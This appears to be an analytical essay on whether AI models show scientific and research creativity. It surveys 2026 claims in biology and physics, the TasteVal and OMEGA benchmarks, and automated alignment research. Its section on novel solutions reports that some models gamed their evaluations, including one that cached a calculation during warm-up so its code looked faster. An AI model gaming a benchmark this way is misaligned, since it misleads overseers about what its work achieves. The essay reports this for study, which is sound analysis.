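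One AI agent noticed a gene for a reverse transcriptase beside a long row of repeating DNA, in a virus that infects bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why this was hard to notice. Ordinary search software sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it misses sequences that are unusual in other ways. Scientists usually find these by looking at the sequences themselves, but nobody can look at billions of them.

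Human scientists then did the laboratory work, which showed that the row produces distinct pieces of RNA but not what the system does. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. No other scientists had reviewed the preprint when it came out.

Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 paper had already described the enzyme in one of these viruses, along with a neighbouring stretch of DNA that codes for no protein. Anthropic claimed that the new part was recognising the repeats and connecting them with the enzyme and a third component.

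Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had already done that too. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he first came across the enzymes in 2022, is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them, and had identified the associated RNA genes more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. His group had not published this, but he had shared a draft of his dissertation and a manuscript with Claude while using it for work. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that many people in the field knew about the systems.

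Mestre does not claim to know that Anthropic's model learned from his drafts, but he says somebody should find out. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them. Yoon and colleagues also report that, in the session records, Claude identified the repeats directly from the DNA. This is decent evidence that Claude found them independently, though training on Mestre's work might have helped it look in the right place sooner.

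If Claude found the system independently, the idea was psychologically creative, since it was new to Claude, but not historically creative, since people in Copenhagen already had it. That would still be impressive, because a system that can repeat in 21 hours an observation that took specialists much longer should sometimes make one that nobody has made before.

### Physics, and a theory of quantum gravity

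Current models are very good at applying the methods of theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems, each of which would take a leading expert almost a day, according to *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026). The physicists who set the test initially marked several of the model's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in their own solutions. But they had designed the problems to test the use of known methods, not the ability to make fundamentally new discoveries.

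Open problems show more clearly what models add. In Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), the physicist Andrew Strominger describes bringing OpenAI a question that he and his colleagues had failed to answer about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it in 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week checking it, partly by hand. Strominger said he felt for a moment that he was working with a creative person, but added that this was "all psychological".

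In September Claude completed a famously long calculation in a simplified theory of particles, and an expert, Lance Dixon, validated the result. Unusually, Claude had helped choose the problem. Anthropic's staff had asked it which of several challenges it was most likely to manage. The mathematician Peter Woit writes in *Some HEP-TH News* that Claude apparently used known methods. He was more interested in a paper by Nathaniel Craig, a physicist visiting OpenAI, on a fifty-year-old difficulty with simulating the weak nuclear force. In *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Woit quotes Craig as saying that he proposed extending a method from the 1990s and that a model, Astra, led the final proof. Craig seems never to have worked on the subject before, so the model may have helped him come up with an idea outside his own field.

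The boldest claim is a theory of quantum gravity. On 25 November, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at OpenAI and is affiliated with Stanford, posted the preprint *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*. It tries to reconcile general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, with quantum mechanics. The usual way of combining them produces infinities that physicists cannot remove.

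*ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) outlines the method. General relativity includes constraints, equations that limit which states of the gravitational field are possible. Chandrasekaran solves these first, using data on intersecting light cones, the surfaces along which flashes of light travel. He then turns the smaller set of independent variables that remains into quantum operators. He gets a finite answer for the creation and annihilation of two gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, where the standard expansion gives infinity. He also recovers the known formula for the entropy of a black hole. РБК-Україна's *400 млн токенів GPT-6* adds that a correction to this formula matches one that the physicist Ashoke Sen had derived by a different method, and that the theory covers only empty space.

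Chandrasekaran worked with GPT-6 Astra for several months and used about 400 million tokens. According to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), he had explained in October how he divides such work. The scientist chooses the question, makes the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter, while agents develop calculations, try alternatives and revise arguments. If he wrote this paper that way, its central idea is probably his.

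Specialists mostly criticized the paper. The main technical objection is that it assumes as an axiom that the laws of general relativity must not depend on the choice of coordinates, without showing that any consistent theory satisfies this axiom along with the others. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* collects other reactions. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim said that the paper solves none of the serious problems. Woit dismissed it as worthless and a publicity stunt. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer complained that it has no testable hypotheses and overlaps with published ideas. Nirmalya Kajuri was kinder and observed that it contains work that would once have taken years.

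These are first reactions to a long paper, and Woit had reason to expect little, since he says he has seen thousands of similar claims come to nothing. But the objections about consistency and testability don't depend on what any critic expected. Agreement with known formulas is also weak evidence for the theory, because anyone constructing such a theory knows in advance which formulas it has to reproduce.

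### Solving a problem and changing a framework

Boden's test for transforming is whether people can now think something they could not have thought before. None of these cases clearly passes. The Navier–Stokes proof extends Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach, the Yang–Mills proof extends Balaban's, and the calculation that Dixon checked used standard tools. Chandrasekaran's theory would change the framework of physics if it were right, but he has not convinced his colleagues that it is a theory.

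It is too early to read much into this. Most of the results date from the autumn of 2026, and people usually recognise a new framework by what others later do with it. A proof that seems mostly technical at first may turn out to contain an idea that mathematicians rely on for decades.

Their length is a more serious problem. A written version of Alpöge's proof came to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians can reuse the ideas in a proof only once they understand why it works, and a Lean check establishes only that it is correct. Nobody has yet learned a new way of thinking by reading 17 million lines of code. Perhaps Alpöge or someone else, very possibly with Claude's help, will extract an idea short enough to explain in a lecture.

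However, a framework can be useful to machines even if people can't understand it. If later models could take apart a proof that no human understands and apply its methods to other problems, something like a change of framework would have happened among machines. Researchers could test for this by checking whether a model with access to the Riemann proof solves other open problems that it fails to solve without the proof.

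The philosopher Sean Kelly would presumably add that the most radical changes alter what a community values, which a theorem seldom does. This standard is higher than Boden's, and most celebrated mathematicians don't meet it either.

### Hassabis's test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a way to test for this kind of creativity without waiting decades to learn whether a discovery changed its field. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew up to about 1911 and see whether it came up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. General relativity is a good choice because it clearly changed the framework of physics. Newton had described gravity as a force between masses, and Einstein described it as the curvature of space and time.

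The examiners would also know what to look for. One sign of success would be the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity gives the extra shift per orbit, in radians, as

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is Newton's constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, and a and e describe the size and shape of the orbit. For Mercury the formula gives about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over the roughly 415 orbits it completes in a century. Astronomers already knew that number in 1911, so it would be in the papers used to train a model. The achievement would be to derive it from a theory with nothing adjusted to fit, as Einstein did.

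A cut-off of 1911 would make the test much easier than a cut-off of 1904. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, had argued that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and had predicted that the Sun bends starlight, though by only half the right amount. The mathematics of curved spaces was more than fifty years old. A model with that cut-off would start with Einstein's best clues and would have to complete his last four years of work on general relativity.

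### Models trained on old text

Several groups have trained models only on old text. Researchers at the University of Zurich built Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-offs from 1913 onwards, mainly to give historians a source with no information about later events. Michael Hla trained a small model on text from before 1900 and showed it descriptions of experiments that later led to quantum mechanics and relativity. It sometimes wrote that light consists of definite quantities of energy, and it even suggested that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Hla judged the model too small for sustained reasoning and described these answers as glimmers of intuition. That seems right, since a statement resembling Einstein's starting point is still far from his equations.

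A failure would be hard to interpret, because so little old text survives in digital form. Ranke-4B was trained on about 80 billion tokens. Llama 3, an ordinary model from 2024, was trained on about 15 trillion, nearly 200 times as many. Einstein read far less than either, but he didn't have to learn language and common sense from his reading. If a model with a 1911 cut-off can't follow an argument in special relativity, its failure to find the general theory shows only that it is a weak model.

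A success might be due to later knowledge leaking into the training. Libraries misdate books, and later editions of old ones have new introductions and footnotes. If one document in 10,000 is from after the cut-off, a corpus of 20 billion tokens includes about 2 million tokens of later text, the equivalent of perhaps twenty books, and one popular account of relativity among them would ruin the test. Later knowledge can also get in during instruction tuning, which comes after the main training and uses example conversations. A modern model that writes or grades these can pass on modern physics without anyone intending it.

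Prompts can also give away part of the answer. Suppose that physicists in 1911 had 1,000 unexplained findings on record, and that an experimenter shows the model the three that turned out to matter. There are about 166 million ways to choose three findings from 1,000, so the choice alone gives the model about 27 bits of information that Einstein had to supply for himself. Asking whether gravity might be related to geometry would give away even more. A fair test would use one general prompt, fixed in advance. It would also count the wrong theories as well as the right one, because a model that proposes a million theories of gravity may include Einstein's without being able to recognise it.

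Testing the model on many discoveries instead of one would partly address this problem. Researchers could pick fifty advances from the decades after the cut-off, most of them too obscure for popular books, and mix them with plausible theories that turned out to be false. If the model selected the true theories well above chance, and did no better on famous advances than on obscure ones, leaks would be an unlikely explanation.

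### OMEGA

Sun, Hu and colleagues built the mathematics benchmark *OMEGA* (2025) to measure Boden's three kinds of creativity under more controlled conditions. They generated problems from templates, so they knew which skills each problem required and could compute the correct answer. They trained a model on some families of problems and tested it on new ones. Exploratory problems used the same skills in more complicated cases, compositional problems combined skills the model had learned separately, and transformative problems required a different method because the familiar one failed.

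For example, someone who has learned to add up the numbers from 1 to 10 one at a time can explore by adding up the numbers from 1 to 50. But adding up the numbers from 1 to a trillion requires another idea, such as pairing the first number with the last.

Reinforcement learning made the model much better at the exploratory problems and somewhat better at the compositional ones, but hardly helped with the transformative ones. This fitted a common view at the time that language models could extend a method but not replace it.

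OMEGA is now mainly of historical interest. Sun, Hu and colleagues trained small models, and far more capable ones have since proved theorems that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove. OMEGA's transformative problems also require less than Boden does, since the better method is new to the solver but familiar to mathematicians. The design is still valuable because it controls what the model practises before the test, and so can separate finding a method from remembering one, at least if the method was also absent from the model's original training. Repeating the experiment with a current model would require filtering its original training data as well, which few people outside the large AI companies could afford.

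### What would count as a clear positive

In mathematics, a clear case of transformation would be a concept or method that appears in no earlier work, that a system introduced without anyone steering it there, and that mathematicians then found useful for other problems. The last condition matters because a proof can be long without being deep. Outsiders would also need to see the prompts and search the training data, because the disputes over Navier–Stokes and Mestre's enzymes show how little anyone can conclude without them.

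Physics requires more, because a consistent theory can still be false. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) uses general relativity as the example to follow. The theory's explanation of Mercury's orbit was impressive, but astronomers had known about the discrepancy for decades. It also made a new prediction, that starlight would bend by twice the Newtonian estimate, which observers confirmed during an eclipse in 1919. A machine's theory would likewise have to predict something that existing theories don't, and people would have to check that prediction by observation.

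Hardly any individual scientist has done anything like this, since even the most original mostly explore, as Boden observed. The Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, goes to at most four people every four years, and many winners earned it by solving hard problems within an existing framework. Even Einstein had help from his friend Marcel Grossmann, who introduced him to the geometry he needed.

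If machines turn out to be unable to transform a field, they will lack an ability that only a few people have shown, usually once or twice in a lifetime. That could keep them from replacing the whole community of AI researchers, whose progress depends partly on those rare moments, but it would not make them less creative than a typical researcher.

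## How machines compare with the researchers who build them

It is easier to test whether AI systems are as creative as a typical AI researcher than whether they can transform a field, because researchers and AI systems can work on the same problems. Several groups ran such tests in 2026. In one, the human participants had recently worked at companies that build leading models, so the test came close to comparing AI systems with the people who build them. Most of the tests gave participants a problem and a score to improve, but one gave only a question, which left them more to decide.

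### TasteVal

AI researchers use the term "research taste" for skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well people and models design experiments and interpret the results when someone else has chosen the problem. It scores what the experiments produce, whereas the reviewers in Si's first experiment had to guess from written proposals whether ideas would work.

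Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks and keep them secret so that models can't train on them. They published a similar, unused task. It provides about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, including spam, menus and machine translations. The participant selects 500 million tokens for training a small language model, and the score is that model's average error in predicting good text in the nine languages. The collection has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, so the participant has to decide, for example, how often to repeat the Zulu.

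Participants describe an experiment in words instead of writing code, which separates their taste from their programming skill. A coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 runs the experiment and reports the results, and it isn't told whether a person or a model is in charge. Each attempt can use 40 hours of computing time on an H100, a chip that developers use to train models.

The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. At least two of them attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best human attempt became the standard for that task. Twenty models made six attempts per task.

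The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time, for the same score

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. When the expert ends up ahead, Jaffe and Sherburn look at how long the expert took to reach the model's final score. If the expert needed 10 hours to match what the model achieved in 40, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. For models far from the experts' level, they use another model as an intermediate comparison and convert the result. They then take a geometric mean over attempts and tasks, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1.

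| Participant | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |

Among these models, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra may be no more efficient than the best experts. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier often varies enormously from task to task. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one task, but excluding it from the comparison hardly changes their results.

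The human standard is high because it is the best result from about three experts per task, while a model's figure is an average over its attempts. But the experts had to work through an AI coding agent. A monitoring program rejected 5.6 of their experiment descriptions per attempt, mostly for being too vague, compared with fewer than one for each of the three leading models. The rejections used no computing time, but they suggest that the experts found the arrangement awkward. Opus 4.8 did about as well when it wrote its own code as when it directed the coding agent. Testing people both ways would show whether the arrangement held them back.

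### Faster, but not much further

The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Final scores have not accelerated in this way. They have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, and Opus 5.5 finished only 14% above the best experts.

The two measures can differ this much because extra computing time brings diminishing returns, so the same advantage can be a large saving in time but only a small improvement in score. Suppose that, near the end of an attempt, every doubling of computing time adds 0.12 to the score. A participant who is 2.3 times as efficient as the expert in effect gets log₂ 2.3 ≈ 1.2 extra doublings, and finishes 1.2 × 0.12 ≈ 0.14 higher.

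The time a model saves matters a great deal for predicting how fast AI research will go. The final score is more informative about originality, because a model could reach the expert's result in half the time by trying familiar methods in a better order. If a model found something important that the experts had missed, it would probably score far above them. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks so that the best possible scores are well beyond what experts achieve, but no model has scored far above the experts.

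The models and the experts also work differently. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment and tended to combine several training runs in one experiment, while experts usually made one change at a time. On average, the best human attempts included about 49 proposed experiments, and Fable 5.1's included about 24.

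Habit may explain some of this. Jaffe and Sherburn modified the software around Opus 5.0 so that the model had to produce at least 200,000 tokens of reasoning and other output between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. The model then often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, although the uncertainty interval includes no improvement.

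A researcher who can predict results well can skip experiments whose outcome is already clear. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts and asked them to predict the scores. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of simply guessing that the next score will equal the last one and the highest accuracy that random variation would allow.

### Inventions by people and by models

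To find out how original the methods were, Jaffe and Sherburn sorted submissions into four classes:

- *Tuned* submissions follow a published recipe or an obvious standard approach, perhaps with different settings.
- *Composed* submissions put published components together in a combination that appears nowhere in the literature, but leave the components essentially unchanged.
- *Modified* submissions change the structure of at least one component.
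- *Invented* submissions include at least one component that does not exist in the literature.

Claude Fable 5.0, with access to the web, labelled 540 submissions, 30 from each of 18 models. None of them counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful tenth of attempts. Most submissions from attempts with a compute multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, and most from more efficient attempts were composed. Each model older than GPT-5.6 Sol had at most one modified submission among its 30.

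Of the experts' submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% were composed, 8% were modified and none were invented. The experts' methods were therefore about as original as those in the models' better attempts, which makes the models' results weaker evidence that models can't invent than they might seem on their own. There were only about two dozen human submissions, so the 8% represents two people.

Samples this small could easily miss a real difference. If experts invented a component in 5% of projects like these and a model did so in only 0.5%, the experts would be ten times as inventive, but the results could still match those observed. A sample of 24 expert projects would include no inventions 29% of the time, and the model's 30 submissions would probably include none.

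The tasks also give little reason to invent new methods. When participants have one chip, 40 hours and a score to maximise, the sensible strategy is to combine methods that already work. The experts presumably knew this, and some of them may have invented new methods in longer projects. So the comparison is good evidence that current models are about as original as experts at short optimisation projects, but weak evidence about how the two compare when they have more time and freedom.

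### Three novel solutions out of 252

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, gave seven models 36 tasks, such as improving a machine-learning model or making a program run faster. Each task started from a working but deliberately poor solution and allowed between 2 and 12 hours. Every model made three attempts at each task, and Li and colleagues kept the best one, which gave them 252 solutions. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to classify the solutions, then reviewed by hand every one it had labelled novel.

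Only three, or 1.2%, passed the review. In one, Kimi-K2.7-Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how parts of the picture were moving and then correcting the remaining errors. All three used only familiar technical building blocks, but in ways that standard approaches to the task don't suggest. In Boden's terms, this is combining or exploring rather than transforming. The largest category, 44% of the solutions, added several known improvements to a standard approach.

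Another 16 solutions exploited a weakness in the evaluation, so there were five times as many shortcuts as novel approaches. In a related experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro was supposed to speed up a calculation. Its program did the calculation during the warm-up and returned the stored answer during the timed test, so it looked faster even though the calculation took just as long. Such a trick may be new, but nobody who wants a faster program would value it.

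The 1.2% figure probably underestimates how often the models had novel ideas. The manual review could remove solutions that Opus had wrongly called novel but could not add novel ones that Opus had put in another category. Li and colleagues also did not count original ideas in a model's second-best attempt.

We can't judge whether the models' rate of 1.2% is high or low without knowing how often people produce novel solutions to the same tasks. The models would be about as original as experts who did so 1% of the time, but far behind experts who did so 20% of the time. We can't estimate the human rate from general impressions of researchers' creativity, because people remember the famous inventions and forget the thousands of competent projects that used existing methods.

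Each of the 36 tasks comes with a reference solution written by an expert. Classifying these solutions by the same rules would be an easy first step. If experts produced novel solutions 10% of the time, there would be only a 2% chance of finding none among the 36. At a rate of 3%, the chance would be 33%, so the sample is too small to detect a modest difference. A better method would be to have several experts work on each task under the same time limit, as in TasteVal, and have the same judges label everyone's solutions without knowing whose they were. A judge who was too strict would then lower the rates for both experts and machines, so the two could still be compared.

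### Ideas for making models safer

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared people's and models' ideas for reducing ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Teams of five agents, all based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one behaviour at a time. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small language model with it for about half an hour, saw the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

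For comparison, 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years submitted 30 ideas on seven of the behaviours. They had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The contest was unfair to the people, and Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 methods, while the people never saw how their ideas performed and could not fix them. The scoring added to this disadvantage, because a method scored zero if it failed to improve any one of several benchmarks or if it damaged the model's general abilities. A good idea with one fixable flaw could therefore score zero. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea got a valid score above zero.

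The novelty comparison is more relevant here. Three Claude models, each sampled twice, searched the literature and rated ideas from 1 to 100 on how much they differed from published work and how surprising they would be to a researcher who knew that work. On sycophancy, the agents' winning method scored 39 and the human ideas 36. On power-seeking, the scores were 42 and 41. Scores of 21 to 40 mean obvious combinations or close variants of known methods, and 41 to 60 mean solid incremental research, so neither side proposed anything very original.

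Differences of one to three points can't show which side was more original, particularly as the judges and agents were all Claude models. A Claude model might find another Claude model's ideas unusually sensible or predictable. Human experts who didn't know where the ideas came from would be better judges.

The ideas can be compared in one case, deception, where the best human idea and the agents' best method both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question. The person focused training on prompts where the model gave in to the pressure. The agents used pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, which taught the model to correct only the false one. Both refinements are sensible, and neither is obviously more creative.

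The agents' ideas for any single behaviour were very similar. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods took the same basic approach, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Starting each agent in a team with a different human idea made the early proposals on one behaviour more varied, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods.

The agents produced more original methods when required to. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues let them train a model only if Claude Sonnet 5 rated the proposal above 60 for surprise. The winning methods then scored 64 and 66 for novelty. This rise is largely a result of the setup, since the agents could resubmit until the judge approved. But the new methods still matched or beat the earlier ones on the benchmarks. In a separate audit using simulated conversations, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the old one, while the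 new method for sycophancy was worse. So the agents' usual tendency to choose obvious methods is partly a default that developers can change, although novelty does not reliably make the methods better.

Chen and colleagues also tried something close to Good's chain of machines improving machines. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than itself. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on the safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic had released after full training. A machine can evidently help to improve a stronger one, at least on ten behaviours that people have already defined and can measure.

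### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Research often starts with a question and no score to improve. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that works with tables of data receives data unlike its training data.

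An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing to write a paper on each question. The original researchers reviewed the papers as they would conference submissions and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The persona paper got 3 out of 4 for originality, its highest mark on any quality, and the other paper got 2, which equalled its highest. The reviewers said the agent's first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and its literature review impressed them. The agent also did all the programming without help, although nearly all the researchers Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck.

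The agent first ran into trouble when it had to interpret the evidence. It rejected promising hypotheses after small, weak experiments and settled on less ambitious claims. For the persona paper, it planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after 5. In the other project, it tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no useful signals existed, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". In both projects, it spent less than half of its budget for model use.

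The agent could send drafts to AI reviewers, including one built into its own software, which rejected every draft. These reviewers identified many of the faults that the human experts later emphasised, but mixed them in with minor complaints. The agent usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing its claims when it should have changed the experiments. An agent can therefore receive repeated criticism without using it to find a better approach.

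Kirgis and colleagues disagree about whether to blame the agent's poor judgment, its lack of creativity or its tendency to stick to an early conclusion. The evidence fits the view that creativity has two separate parts. The agent was good enough at thinking of initial ideas, but poor at recognising that an approach had failed and thinking of another.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsh. Two papers is also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and nearly all the same problems appeared, so they are less likely to be a quirk of one model.

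There is no human base rate here either. The original researchers had worked on their questions for months, and NeurIPS rejects most of the papers it receives. In a fair comparison, other experienced researchers would get the same question and six days to work on it, and reviewers would judge both papers without knowing who wrote them. People might also produce weak papers under those conditions, though they would probably be less likely to stop exploring after five hours with most of a week left.

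Opus 4.8 was also the model behind the agents in Chen and colleagues' study, and it finished about level with the best experts in TasteVal. So the same model did well when it had a clear score to improve, and badly when it had to work out for itself what would count as an answer. The studies differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the missing score was the cause. Newer models have overtaken Opus 4.8 on TasteVal and may also do better on open questions.

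TasteVal includes a more direct test of the effect of a clear score. In modified versions of four tasks, models knew that someone would score their work but not how. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts never attempted the modified versions and might have slowed down on them too, so these figures may overstate how much the models' performance fell relative to people's.

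### What the companies measure

AI companies know far more than outsiders about how their models contribute to research, but the figures they publish mostly measure how much work the models do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

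This is an important change in how the company works, but leading a project is different from having an original idea. Claude could lead 26% of the work and supply almost none of the new ideas, or most of the ones that mattered. Its share can also rise without any change in what it can do. Suppose Claude leads 20 of 100 projects, and the company adds 80 routine projects for Claude to lead because it is cheap. Claude now leads 100 of 180 projects, or 56%.

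OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced, also in September, that the company had by its own measurements reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. A system might do such tasks very well without ever having an original idea about what to study.

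Measurements of speed have the same limitation. The website Globaia reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed AI research at Anthropic in November and estimated that progress had become about twice as fast. But research can speed up because people's ideas get tested sooner, even if the machines contribute no ideas.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Public information about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes sorting the work into standard tasks, as the US government's O\*NET database does for ordinary jobs. Companies could then report separately how much models help with coding an experiment and how much they help with choosing the next one.

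To measure originality, a company could list the hundred changes that most improved its models over the past year. Independent researchers could then trace whether a person or a machine first proposed each one, and whether the idea came from earlier work. Repeating this every year would show whether machines were taking over the inventive part of AI research or only other parts.

### Work that nobody has tested

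In all of these comparisons, people chose the problems. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the TasteVal tasks, Chen and colleagues picked the behaviours and benchmarks, and the NeurIPS researchers supplied their own questions. A model could match experts on every task they set and still be unable to come up with good problems itself.

Feedback also came quickly. Scoring a TasteVal submission usually takes less than ten minutes, and the agents in Chen and colleagues' study could test a method in half an hour. Developers of large models may have to wait months to learn whether a decision was right. Chen and colleagues expect such delays to slow automated work on safety, because some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days.

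The ability to found a new line of research is even harder to test. A small group of researchers kept working on neural networks when most of their colleagues considered them a dead end. A reviewer who judged that work after six days, or even six years, might well have rejected it. Its value became clear only after computers were fast enough and other people had built on it.

Founding a new line of research is also rare. Suppose that one in 200 projects by experienced researchers does so. A study with 24 human projects, as many as TasteVal had experts, would have an 89% chance of including none. For a 95% chance of including at least one, it would need about 600 human projects, and as many by machines for comparison. Each project would have to run for far longer than 40 hours of computing, and the judges would have to wait years to find out which had succeeded.

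## Whether many copies can make up for less creative individuals

A research community can make progress even if most of its members rarely have an original idea, because everyone can use the best ideas that anyone has. A company can run many copies of an AI model, so the copies together might likewise match a whole field, even if each one is less creative than a typical researcher.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading AI developer already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes AI systems that do AI research at expert level and cost about as much to run as today's systems. The paper's 22 authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

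A research community also has tools, but AI systems can use most of them too. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* points out that people design new machines with the help of a vast collection of existing ones. It quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who gives the example of Intel using computers to design the faster chips that will go into its next computers. Copies of an AI model may still lack the variety of a research community. Researchers have had different teachers, read different papers and seen different projects fail, whereas the copies have identical weights and differ only in their instructions, the material they are given and random sampling.

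### The best of many ideas

Suppose 100 people each propose one idea for solving a problem, and the quality of their ideas is normally distributed. We should expect the best idea to be 2.51 standard deviations better than the average human idea.

Now suppose that machines propose 10,000 ideas whose scores have the same spread but an average that is 1 lower. About 84% of people's ideas are then better than the average machine idea. But the best of 10,000 ideas is expected to score 3.85 above the group's average, so the best machine idea should score about 2.85 and beat the best human one.

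This assumes that the machines' ideas are independent. If all the copies share a mistaken assumption, their ideas on that problem will tend to be bad together. We can represent this by splitting the quality of each idea into a part that all the machine ideas on a problem share and a part of its own. If the correlation between any two ideas is ρ, the expected score of the best is

√(1 − ρ) · m(n) − 1

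where m(n) is again the expected largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. At ρ = 0.5 this gives 0.707 × 3.85 − 1 = 1.72, far below the people's 2.51. The two groups break even at a correlation of about 0.17. At 0.5, the machines would need roughly 1.6 million ideas to catch up with 100 people.

The result also depends on how much worse the average machine idea is:

| Correlation between machine ideas | Best of 10,000 if the average is 1 lower | If it is 0.5 lower | If it is equal |
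|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.85 | 3.35 | 3.85 |
| 0.17 | 2.51 | 3.01 | 3.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 2.22 | 2.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.72 |

If machines' ideas are as good as people's on average, 10,000 of them will beat 100 human ideas even at a correlation of 0.5.

The comparison slightly understates the machines' chances because it treats people's ideas as independent, when researchers in a field read the same textbooks and follow the same fashions. If people's ideas correlate at 0.2, their expected best falls to 2.24 and the break-even correlation for the machines rises to about 0.29. These figures are also averages over many problems. Even with a correlation of 0.5 and an average 1 lower, the machines would have the best idea on just under one problem in five, because the assumption they share is sometimes a good one.

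### Recognising the best idea

The best of 10,000 ideas is useless if nobody can tell which one it is. As with Si's agent, a judge whose ratings correlate with quality at r picks an idea that is, on average, r times as far above the mean as a perfect judge's pick. Having 100 times as many ideas gives the machines an advantage of 3.85 − 2.51 = 1.34 standard deviations with a perfect judge, but only 1.34r with an imperfect one. To make up for a mean that is 1 standard deviation lower, r has to be at least 0.74, even if the ideas are independent.

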